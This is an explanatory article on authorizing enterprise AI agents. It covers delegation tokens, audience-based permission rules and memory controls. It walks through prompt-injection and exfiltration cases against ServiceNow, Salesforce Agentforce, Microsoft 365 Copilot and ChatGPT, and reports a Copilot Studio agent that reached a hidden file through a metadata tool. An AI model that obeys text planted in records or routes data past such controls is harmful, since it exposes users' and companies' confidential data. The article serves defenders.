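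The work programme in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* includes new ways to authorize automated agents that work for users, even across organisations. A more general method for carrying identity and authorization between organisations is further along, and the IETF asked for final comments on it by 11 May 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. According to Hartman, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 that identified existing standards under consideration for agents, including OAuth.

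### BodySnatcher: the right permissions for the wrong person

A token is unreliable if the identity check behind it is weak. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found that part of ServiceNow lacked an adequate identity check. The flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.

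ServiceNow lets outside chat programs and agents send messages to the platform. The outside program presents a secret, and the platform links the sender to a user account. AppOmni found that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer company. Anyone with that secret could link themselves to a user's account by supplying the user's email address, without a password or a second proof of identity. The platform still enforced the account's permissions, but because authentication had failed, it let someone else use them.

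AppOmni judged that the flaw would have done little harm on its own. An impersonator could message support staff in somebody else's name but couldn't receive the answer. Access to agents made it much more serious. Someone who knew an administrator's email address could run agents with the administrator's authority, and one agent ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table. AppOmni used it to create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the impersonator could confirm as the administrator.

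Requiring both the agent and the user to have permission wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the agent could write almost anywhere and the supposed user was an administrator. The impersonator could have done much less with an agent restricted to tickets.

On 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow deployed fixes to most of the systems it hosts. It replaced the secrets and removed the powerful agent. Companies that host the software themselves had to install updates. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

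AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, warns that companies may repeat the mistake in their own integrations. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity before linking an outside account. It also recommends switching off unused agents, because the attack could reach any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to run, even one nobody had deployed to a chat channel.

### Narrowing authority when one agent calls another

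Agents can also pass work to each other, as ServiceNow's agents do when one recruits another for part of a job. Suppose the support agent asks a search agent to find the customer's earlier complaints. If it hands over its own credential, the search agent can also draft replies, which its task doesn't require. A safer credential allows each agent to pass on the same authority or less:

support agent's authority ⊇ search agent's authority ⊇ authority of any agent it calls

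A macaroon is a token that enforces this with cryptography. The platform starts with a secret key and uses a function H that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Each new restriction goes into the next calculation:

s₀ = H(secret key, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "tickets only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

The support agent holds s₁ and calculates s₂ before it calls the search agent. It passes on s₂ and the list of restrictions, but not s₁. When the search agent uses the token, the platform repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks that the result matches. The search agent can add another restriction in the same way, such as one customer's name. It can't remove "read only", because that would require s₁.

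Zhou and Zhang describe several research designs that limit delegation between agents. CAPMAS uses macaroons and selects the initial scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls. (Several unrelated IETF proposals use the same abbreviation.) SAGA separates the right to contact another agent from the right to have it carry out a request, and limits the number of requests.

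Narrowing can't correct a scope that was too broad at the start. If CAPMAS mistakenly selects access to contracts for a delivery question, the macaroon still enforces that scope. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a system can lose restrictions when it turns a policy into a credential. The clerk might approve one particular reply to one customer, while the token specifies only "send replies". The platform would accept the token and let the agent send any text to any customer.

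SUDP, another design in their survey, avoids this by tying the user's approval to an exact description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description. This works well for sending a finished reply, but less well for a search whose next step depends on what the agent finds.

### Two agents and one permitted purchase

Even when each delegated credential is correctly narrowed, several together can allow more than the original agent was permitted to do. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others. Suppose the company needs one replacement headset, and the two agents try different suppliers. If each has a credential for one purchase, both can buy a headset without exceeding their own limits, and the company ends up with two.

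The credentials limit each agent separately, whereas the task requires a limit on the total:

purchases by A + purchases by B ≤ 1

If the original agent has a budget of $100, it could give agents A and B $50 each. It can't split permission to buy a single headset, so it would have to choose one buyer in advance or let A and B draw on a shared allowance.

An ordinary shared counter could let both agents use the last remaining purchase, because both might read it before either has bought anything. An atomic reservation prevents this by checking the allowance and deducting from it in one step that no other agent can interrupt.

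| Step | Ordinary counter | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks: one purchase left | A checks and reserves: none left |
| 2 | B checks: one purchase left | B tries to reserve and is refused |
| 3 | A buys a headset | A buys a headset |
| 4 | B buys a headset | B cannot buy |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

Every way of making a purchase has to use the reservation. If B also has a company credit card number and a supplier's website will accept it, B can still buy the second headset.

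A reservation also has to stay in place while the system doesn't know whether an order went through. Suppose A sends its order and the connection fails before the supplier replies. If the system releases the reservation, B could buy a headset while A's order is already on its way. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reservation until the supplier confirms what happened. Revoking A's permission would block another attempt but wouldn't cancel an order the supplier has already received.

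If A tries again, it should give the order the same identification number, so that a supplier that detects duplicates can ignore the second request. This works well for conventional software, which repeats the request exactly. An agent may instead respond to the failure by changing the order, splitting it in two, or choosing another supplier, and the old number no longer identifies what it is trying to buy. The reservation therefore has to be tied to the task of obtaining one headset, whichever order the agent tries next.

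## How does sharing data defeat permission checks?

Narrow credentials limit where an agent may read and write, but they don't control what it writes. The agent can therefore copy data from a restricted record to a place that many more people can read, even though every permission check worked correctly.

### Reading in one module and writing in another

Suppose the company sets up a scheduling agent to reassign tickets when a clerk is ill. The agent can read personnel records in the HR module and write internal notes in the support module. It reads that a clerk named Tom is off until 14 March after back surgery, so it passes his tickets to colleagues and adds a note to each one saying why he is away.

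| Step | What the platform checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens Tom's personnel record | Whether the agent may read personnel records | Allowed |
| The agent adds a note to a ticket | Whether the agent may write notes | Allowed |
| Another clerk opens the ticket | Whether the clerk may read notes | Allowed |

Tom's colleagues now know about his operation, although none of them can open an HR record. The platform protects the personnel record, but the note is a new record in another module, so that module's access rules apply to it. An HR manager who also writes ticket notes could disclose the same information this way, but would probably know not to.

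Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent needs both for its job. The company could instead replace the agent's access to personnel records with a tool that returns only the dates of an absence, so the agent would have no medical information to repeat.

These paths multiply faster than the permissions that create them. An agent that can read and write in *n* modules has 2*n* permissions for an administrator to review, but it can carry data from each module to every other:

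paths between modules = *n* × (*n* − 1)

With three modules there are six permissions and six paths. With ten modules there are 20 permissions and 90 paths.

A path can also run through two agents. If one agent copies staffing data from HR into the sales module and another copies sales notes into tickets, personnel data can reach the support clerks. Neither agent connects HR to support on its own, so reviewing each agent separately would miss the path. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, calls this kind of threat compositional, because an agent can learn a fact in one conversation, store it in a summary and later retrieve it for different people.

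### Files that too many people can open

Data can also leak without being copied if too many people already have access to it. According to John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, Microsoft 365 Copilot stays within the user's own permissions, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended. Their access comes from sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing and lists it among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

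Before AI assistants, the effort of searching protected sensitive files that were shared too widely. If a salary spreadsheet were among 40,000 files that every employee could open, someone who spent ten seconds on each file would need about 111 hours to check them all. An assistant might find the spreadsheet in seconds, perhaps in answer to an innocent question about next year's budget.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that the designers of permission systems assumed friction would deter curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated. He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, but his point about friction is still persuasive.

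Before Copilot, Microsoft's Delve app caused an uproar by showing people sensitive documents that they already had permission to open, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025). They had access because permissions had been set carelessly, usually for whole sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files. Copilot was even better than Delve at finding such documents.

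### Hidden sites that agents can still read

Correcting the permissions on thousands of sites takes time. In the meantime, Microsoft offers a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, which removes a site from company-wide search and Copilot's chat. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that the setting leaves permissions unchanged, so anyone with access can still open the files. Users can still find files they own or have recently used, and searches started from within the site work as before.

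An administrator could easily expect the switch to do more than it does, since it is in a section labelled "Restrict content from Microsoft 365 Copilot". On a site with more than 500,000 items, search and Copilot may also take over a week to reflect the change. Microsoft warns against hiding too many sites, because Copilot may give incomplete or inaccurate answers when it has less material to work from.

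In November 2026, Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov published a test of whether an agent would respect the Restricted Content Discovery setting. They hid a site containing two Word documents, then searched for a distinctive keyword using an account with full access to the files (Heil, 2026, *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents*). Company-wide search and Copilot's chat and search found nothing. A search within the site found the file, as Microsoft's documentation says it should.

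They then put the question to an agent built in Copilot Studio, with the hidden site configured as a knowledge source. The agent searched for the exact word and then by meaning, but neither search returned any results. It tried several variations. Then, without being told to try another method, it switched to a tool that filters files by metadata, such as the date of the last change, and used it to list the site's files. The list included the hidden document, which the agent analysed and summarised with citations.

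The agent didn't bypass any permission, because the account could already open the document. The builder had also pointed the agent at that site, where an ordinary search would have found the file too. The test covered only two documents in one company's installation, and Kusenberg and Karafilov did not try it with a site shared with a broad group of employees. A conventional search program would have stopped at zero results, but an agent may have other search tools, and the test shows that a setting that governs some of them won't necessarily govern the rest.

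Heil recommends correcting permissions and, for sites that must stay closed, using a different setting, Restricted Access Control, which limits who can open the site at all. He also suggests running the same request from the accounts of the agent's builder, an ordinary member and someone without access, since a test with a single privileged account can't show where the permission boundary lies.

Companies can also tell Copilot to skip particular emails and documents by labelling them confidential. On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault that let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite policies meant to prevent it. The inbox appears to have been unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February.

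Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible because the emails were the user's own. But the companies had set the policy to keep the text out of Copilot altogether, and it failed to do that. A user who pasted a Copilot summary of the emails into a shared document could also have spread their contents without the label.

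### A finance chief's agent in a shared channel

An agent that uses one person's permissions in a group chat can reveal data that other members aren't allowed to see. The OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, gives an example in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). A company's chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The officer can see salary data that some members of the channel can't, so the agent may disclose salaries to those members.

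Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, sets the same story in a Slack channel, where a junior analyst asks for the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent opens budget spreadsheets, pay plans and executive salary schedules, all of which the finance chief is allowed to read. It then posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel.

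The remedy is the same as in that group chat: the agent may use only what every member can read. Suppose the channel has three members with these permissions:

| | Travel rules | Department budgets | Pay plans | Executive salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finance manager | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Junior analyst | yes | yes | no | no |
| **All three** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **no** |

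The last row is the intersection of the rows above it:

what the agent may use = chief's permissions ∩ manager's permissions ∩ analyst's permissions

The agent may post a total for compensation if the department budgets include one, but if the total appears only in the pay plans, the agent has to leave the question unanswered. Anyone who asks in this channel would get the same reply, even the finance chief, because the analyst would read it too. In a private chat with the finance chief, the agent could use all four sources.

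The wording of a refusal can also leak information. "I can't discuss the executive bonuses here" would reveal that there are some. In Liu's design, a direct lookup returns the same "not found" message whether an item is missing or forbidden.

The platform should apply the rule before the agent retrieves anything. Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity software company Okta, proposes giving the agent a credential limited to the permissions that all members share. The agent then never receives the salary file. A filter on the finished answer would have to detect a salary even when the model had rounded it or described it as "twice the manager's pay".

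The same rule applies to email. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of an employee, Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. If the assistant searches everything Alice may read, a document forbidden to Bob can influence the draft. Bob could also hide an instruction in his email that makes the assistant encode restricted data in innocent-looking text, which Alice could read and approve without noticing the data. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require everyone in an exchange, including its recipients, to be authorised to see any content the model uses.

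When the support agent drafts a reply to an outside customer, this rule limits it to that customer's own tickets and published help articles. The agent would then have nothing to send in response to a hidden request for other customers' tickets.

### What the rule costs

Each new member can only shrink the intersection, so large channels get emptier answers. If each member could open 90% of the relevant files, independently of the others, ten members would have only about 35% in common:

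0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Real permissions usually overlap more than this, because colleagues tend to belong to the same groups. But a single guest from another company could leave the agent with almost no sources.

The agent computes the intersection of permissions for the people in the channel when it answers, but someone who joins next month may be able to read the old reply. The company could hide old messages from new members, or compute the intersection for everyone who might plausibly join, which would leave even less information in the answers. The problem is worse when an agent writes into a shared document or code repository, where the text may stay for years.

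The rule also depends on accurate permissions. If someone accidentally shares the executive salary file with the whole company, every member has access to it, so it falls within the intersection of their permissions. The agent may then post the chief executive's salary without breaking the rule. Kolhe therefore recommends continuously reviewing permissions as well as applying the rule.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, agents have no standard way to respect the permissions that all members of a channel share. Attribute rules and other fine-grained controls can help, but they are complex to implement. A company that wants to limit agents to these shared permissions today has to build or buy a way to do it, and make sure it covers every tool the agent can use to fetch data.

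### Memories and summaries that outlast a permission

Many agents save facts from one conversation to use in later ones. These memories are copies, so the platform's permission check on the original record doesn't automatically apply to them.

Suppose the support agent is allowed to read contracts on Monday and records in its memory that a customer pays 12% below the list price. On Tuesday an administrator removes its access to the sales module. On Wednesday a clerk asks about the customer, and the agent answers from memory. The sales module never receives a request, so it can't refuse one. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing the result of an old check also applies to reusing data obtained under that check.

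Liu proposes giving each memory an audience, made up of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The system adds a memory to the model's input only if everyone who will see the answer belongs to that audience:

current viewers ⊆ memory's audience

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For an HR manager's assistant that also talks to two employees, Alice and Bob, the rule gives these results:

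| Memory | Audience | Manager, Alice and Bob in a group | Manager and Bob | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team meeting is on Tuesday | Manager, Alice, Bob | use | use | leave out |
| Alice plans to resign | Manager, Alice | leave out | leave out | leave out |
| The office opens at eight | Public | use | use | use |

The assistant can tell Bob about the meeting in a private chat, even though it learned about the meeting in the group. A system that kept a separate memory for each conversation couldn't do this. If the assistant can't determine who is present, it assumes anyone might be and uses only public memories.

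The rule sometimes withholds things that everyone in a group already knows. If Alice and Bob have each told the assistant privately that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the assistant holds two memories with different audiences and can use neither in a group that includes them both. Liu accepts this because combining the memories would require the system to judge from their content that they state the same fact, and a wrong judgement could leak something.

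Summaries need an audience of their own. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extends the rule to them by taking the intersection of the sources' audiences. A summary that draws on the group conversation and on Alice's private one is for the manager and Alice only:

{manager, Alice, Bob} ∩ {manager, Alice} = {manager, Alice}

Bob then loses the harmless parts too, unless the system writes a separate summary for each audience. If a summary's sources are unknown, the system withholds it. The extended rule also checks whether a memory's sources are still valid. If the system marks the contract data as revoked, it excludes the memory of the 12% discount from the next call to the model. This works only if the system has recorded which contract the memory came from and detects the change in the sales module.

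Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. Without it, a system that retrieved memories by relevance alone put at least one forbidden item into 82% of the inputs it assembled. With the rule, two separately built memory systems assembled 200,000 inputs without a forbidden item. That result follows from the design, so it mainly shows that the software implemented the rule correctly. Liu generated the histories to include facts about other people, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how often companies' agents leak.

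More surprisingly, the audience rule also improved the retrieval of useful memories. When the system retrieved five memories by relevance alone, they contained 67% of the permitted evidence needed for an answer. With the audience rule, they contained 97%, because the rule removed forbidden facts about other people before the ranking, and those facts had been taking up some of the five places. A system that ranked 20 candidates first and then dropped the forbidden ones also reached 97%, because in this test the forbidden items never filled all 20 places.

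So a company may be able to keep an agent's memory confidential without making it less accurate, at least when the memory holds many similar facts about different people. The rule still works only if the system correctly identifies who is present. If it mistakes Bob's phone number for Alice's, it will give Bob the information Alice is allowed to see.

Training a model on company documents creates a copy that is harder to control, because nobody can easily remove one document from the trained model. Bhatt and colleagues would let an employee use such a model only if the employee may read every document in its training data. For a company with 100 employees, all of whom can read 1,000 documents, and 20 managers who can read 6,000, the choice looks like this:

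| Model for | Documents used | Employees × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 |
| Managers only | 6,000 | 20 × 6,000 = 120,000 |

One proposed strategy is to choose the combination with the largest product, which here produces a better-informed model that 80 employees can't use. An administrator can also name the users first and train only on documents that all of them may read. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which trains models on customers' own data, uses a version of this approach. But a manager who later loses access to a document can still ask the model about it, unless the company withdraws the model.

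### A service that separate accounts had in common

Two agents that share no records may still have a path between them through the software that supports both. In September 2026, Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, reported such a path between separate ChatGPT accounts.

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments without direct internet access. Containers from different accounts couldn't communicate. But code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let all the containers fetch them from one internal service. That service also stored properties, short pieces of text attached to a package. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials a container used to fetch packages also let it change some of these properties.

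The researchers wrote a property from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that they could send longer data by splitting it into pieces. An outsider could read an account's data only after the victim pasted a hostile prompt, opened a shared conversation containing one, or used a custom version of ChatGPT with one hidden in its settings.

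After that, any ordinary message from the victim could start the attack. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question while collecting a hidden command from the package service. It read email through the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result in the service for the attacker's account to collect. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026), how much an attacker could obtain depended on which apps the victim had connected. OpenAI has since shut down the package service.

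The agent had permission to read the email and to write to the package service, just as the scheduling agent could read personnel records and write ticket notes. But an administrator reviewing the victim's connected apps would have seen only Gmail, because the package service was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Read-only credentials for that service would have prevented this, and the containers needed only read access to fetch packages.

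## How can text in a record make an agent act outside its role?

Business platforms accept text from outsiders. Customers open tickets, potential buyers fill in forms on public websites, and anyone can email an employee. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection without having a login to the agent or persuading the victim to paste anything.

An attacker puts an instruction in a record they are allowed to create. Later, a trusted user asks an agent for routine help, and the agent reads that record. If the model treats the text as an instruction, the agent carries it out with the user's authority. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection.

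The platform checks the attacker's permissions only when they create the record containing the instruction. After that, every permission check on the agent's actions uses the trusted user's permissions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares the model to a program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. The compiler at Tymshare worked the same way, so the agent is also a confused deputy.

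An attacker who wants to steal data also needs some way to receive it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on Ravia's article, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, hostile text and a way out (the Rule of Two turns a similar observation into a limit on agents). The way out doesn't have to lead outside the platform:

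ways out = places the agent can write or send to ∩ places the attacker can read

Researchers demonstrated such attacks on ServiceNow, Salesforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot in the five cases below. No published account of these cases describes a theft from a real company. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because a successful attack would appear in the logs as permitted actions by a trusted user.

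### How agents find each other on ServiceNow

ServiceNow encourages companies to build several specialised agents that work together. Its *Explore AI agents* gives the example of a password reset, in which one agent works out what the employee wants, a second verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. A component called the orchestrator coordinates them. According to its *Create an AI agent*, collaboration gives better results with fewer calls to the language model.

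A developer can put agents together in a workflow in advance, but agents can also find each other during a job. When one can't complete a request alone, the orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent to help. AppOmni calls this agent discovery and lists three conditions for it:

1. The language model supports discovery. Both models that customers could choose at the time did.
2. The agents belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically groups agents into a team when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant.
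3. The agent to be found is marked as discoverable. ServiceNow does this by default when someone publishes an agent.

A company could therefore meet all three conditions without anyone deciding that its agents should call each other. The name of the third setting doesn't make it obvious that they can. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* explains that a discoverable agent runs when it matches something a user has said. An administrator who read only that might not realise that other agents can find the agent too.

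### A ticket-sorting agent recruits a record editor

In November 2025, AppOmni's Aaron Costello published a test of two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One sorts support tickets by reading and summarising them. The other can read, create and update records in any table derived from the platform's general task table. Only an administrator could use either agent. Costello created an ordinary user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's.

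As the ordinary user, Costello opened a ticket containing an instruction to copy a restricted ticket's description into the new ticket. The administrator then had the sorting agent process the new ticket. The sorting agent's job didn't include editing records, but the record-management agent on the same team could edit them.

| Step | What the platform checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary user opens a ticket | Whether this user may create tickets | Allowed |
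| The sorting agent reads the ticket | Whether the administrator may read it | Allowed |
| The sorting agent recruits the record-management agent | Whether the second agent is on the team and discoverable | Allowed |
| The agents read the restricted ticket | Whether the administrator may read it | Allowed |
| The record-management agent copies its text into the new ticket | Whether the administrator may edit the new ticket | Allowed |
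| The ordinary user opens the new ticket again | Whether this user may read their own ticket | Allowed |

The ordinary user could now read the restricted text, although the access control list would have blocked them from opening the restricted ticket directly. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test and didn't prevent the copying.

In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. That does more lasting damage than copying one ticket, because the attacker can then use the platform directly. On systems set up to send email, agents could also send the contents of records to an outside address.

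Requiring both the agent and its caller to have permission would not have protected the restricted ticket, because the caller was an administrator and the record-management agent was supposed to edit tickets. A role mask might have kept that agent from granting the administrator role. But a mask that lets the agent read and edit tickets in general also lets it copy text from one ticket to another.

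The missing check concerned the people who would see the copy. The audience rule for shared channels can be applied to records as well:

readers of the new ticket ⊆ readers of the restricted ticket

The ordinary user could read the new ticket but not the restricted one, so a platform that enforced this condition would not have copied the text.

### Intended behaviour, and the case for separate teams

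ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risks and credited AppOmni with the finding. In early 2026, agent discovery was still on by default.

ServiceNow and Costello agree about what happened, and both described it as expected behaviour under the default settings. ServiceNow's confirmation makes the test good evidence that the attack was possible. AppOmni gives no success rate, so the test doesn't show how reliably an attacker could repeat it.

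The classification still matters to customers. ServiceNow treated BodySnatcher, the flaw that let outsiders impersonate users, as a vulnerability and released a fix. But it considers agent discovery a feature, so each company has to learn about the risk and change its own settings.

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. The reason becomes clear from what a hostile ticket can reach when the agents run with their caller's permissions:

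reach of a hostile ticket = (tools of agent 1 ∪ tools of agent 2 ∪ …) ∩ caller's permissions

Every agent that joins the team can enlarge the first part of this expression, even if nobody changes the agent that reads tickets. The number of possible calls also grows quickly with team size. In a team of 12 agents, each can recruit 11 others, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 caller-helper pairs. Splitting the same 12 agents into four teams of three reduces this to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A hostile ticket can't get the ticket-sorting agent to recruit an agent that can edit arbitrary records if its team doesn't have one.

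However, separate teams remove some of the flexibility that ServiceNow presents as the benefit of specialised agents, because an agent can no longer get unexpected help from outside its team. Someone also has to decide which agents belong together and revisit that decision whenever the company adds an agent.

Some tasks cannot be divided safely. In the password example, the agent that reads the employee's request has to work with the agent that resets the password, so a hostile request could still reach the second through the first. AppOmni acknowledges that an attack can succeed within a team, but says separation limits the damage to what that team can do.

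Administrators can make part of this division when they publish an agent by selecting the assistants in which it is discoverable and the user roles that can access it, as ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes. In Costello's test, it would have helped to keep the record-management agent out of the assistant that sorts tickets. The agent was already restricted to administrators, but that didn't help because an administrator started the job.

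Costello told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to have a person approve the agents' actions, which would give up much of the automation. He argued that companies should at least have to opt in to agent discovery, a modest request since those that want collaboration could still switch discovery on. Separate teams seem most worthwhile for agents that read text from outsiders, because the lost flexibility is small compared with what an attacker could otherwise reach through a hostile ticket.

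### Two attacks through the same Salesforce form

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website. Each submission creates a record of a potential customer, called a lead, in the company's sales database. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that a sales agent may later read.

In July 2025 the security company Noma Security reported an attack it named ForcedLeak, which used this form. The Hacker News gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10. Noma put an instruction in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead, the agent did so but also followed the hidden instruction, searching the database for sensitive information about leads and sending the results to a web address that Noma controlled.

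The employee was allowed to ask, and the agent was allowed to read leads. The destination was also on Salesforce's list of trusted web domains, but that domain's registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The check compared the domain's name with the list, so it didn't detect that the owner had changed. As in the ServiceNow case, no check tested whether the person who filled in the form had the right to see the data.

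Salesforce had recovered the domain by 8 September 2025 and started enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce described the list as a further layer of defence against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". It thus acknowledged that the list could stop data from leaving by one route but would not stop an agent from following hostile text in a lead.

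On 24 September 2026, almost a year after ForcedLeak became public, researchers at Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, another attack that got data out. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it also began with a hostile Web-to-Lead submission, and that it bypassed the control that removes untrusted addresses from an agent's output. The attacker didn't need to log in, and the victim didn't need to click on anything. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed its fix for the address control on 18 August.

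SalesBleed exposed company names, deal sizes and other account data. The subagent that processed the lead already had a tool for querying records, and in a typical installation that tool could reach accounts and contacts as well as leads. Zenity therefore didn't have to get one agent to recruit another, unlike the attacker in Costello's test.

Salesforce already gives each subagent its own actions, but one of those actions was a general query tool, so separate teams would not have helped here. An administrator who saw a single read-only tool on the list might have thought the role was narrow, even though the tool could read much of the sales database.

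The company could instead give the subagent a tool that opens only the lead it is processing. A hostile submission could then make the subagent reveal little more than what the attacker had typed into the form. If the sales team also wants to know whether a lead comes from an existing customer, a second tool could return yes or no. An attacker might still learn that fact, but not the size of the customer's contract.

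Salesforce advises developers to define an agent's role tightly to reduce the risk of it responding to unauthorised requests. In SalesBleed, however, the scope of the query tool mattered more than how the developer described the subagent's job.

### Closing one way out of Microsoft 365 Copilot left others

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a much broader role than a sales agent. To answer an employee's question, it can search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email the employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with confidential documents.

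In the EchoLeak attack, which Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security found in 2025, an outsider emailed hostile instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider's server. The attack could expose anything in the model's input at that moment, including documents Copilot had just found and earlier messages in the chat.

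*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, lists several defences Microsoft had in place: a classifier that looks for prompt injection, a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's output, and a browser rule that blocks content from unapproved domains. The attack got past all of them. The employee had the right to read the internal documents, so no permission check stopped Copilot from retrieving them. The system had no rule to keep an outsider's email from influencing what Copilot did with them.

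Ravia's team reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft was releasing a fix by June. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

On 3 December 2026 the same team, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Each again started with an email that the victim didn't have to open, and Microsoft's injection classifier again failed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacks used three different ways out, any of which worked without the others:

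| Way out | Why existing protection didn't close it | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image address in Copilot's answer | Bing fetched the image, and the browser's restrictions don't cover Bing | 15 November |
| A link in a document that Copilot created | A Microsoft background service opened the link while processing the file | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The isolation meant to block internet access was incomplete | 17 September |

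The first two worked because other Microsoft services contacted outside servers on Copilot's behalf. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* notes that the rule on loading images applies only to the browser. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the third contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which said the environment for running code had no outgoing network access.

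Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. In June 2026 another company, Varonis, had published a different attack on Copilot's search that required one click, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported. The ReLeak researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Their employer sells security products, but Microsoft did have to patch all three flaws.

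### What would have stopped these attacks

Filters that look for hostile text failed in the ServiceNow test and in both sets of Copilot attacks. Ravia explains that good training data for such filters is scarce, and that an injection can hide in almost any subject, tone or language. An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. After 300 attempts, the chance that the filter has caught them all is about 5%:

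0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Real attempts aren't independent, and a company might notice 300 strange emails. But an attacker can test prompts on their own copy of the product before sending anything to the victim. Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate and test their hostile prompts, which makes it easy to try many of them.

Filtering output is easier than filtering input, because comparing a web address with a list is simpler than judging the purpose of a text. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses was a sensible response to ForcedLeak, but it works only if the list is accurate and every service that can send data applies it. The list also doesn't stop leaks within the platform. In Costello's test, the stolen text went into an ordinary ticket, so there was no web address to check.

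ServiceNow offers a filter called Now Assist Guardian, which uses a small language model to check for prompt injection. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* presents it as one layer alongside access control lists and role masking. That is a reasonable use for a filter, which can stop crude attacks and alert investigators to others, but a company shouldn't give an agent more authority because a filter is in place.

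Safer defaults would have helped most on ServiceNow, where customers controlled every setting behind the attack. A company that had never asked for agent discovery could have kept it off without losing anything it used. Defaults would have made little difference to EchoLeak, because Copilot's customers had no setting that could prevent it and had to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

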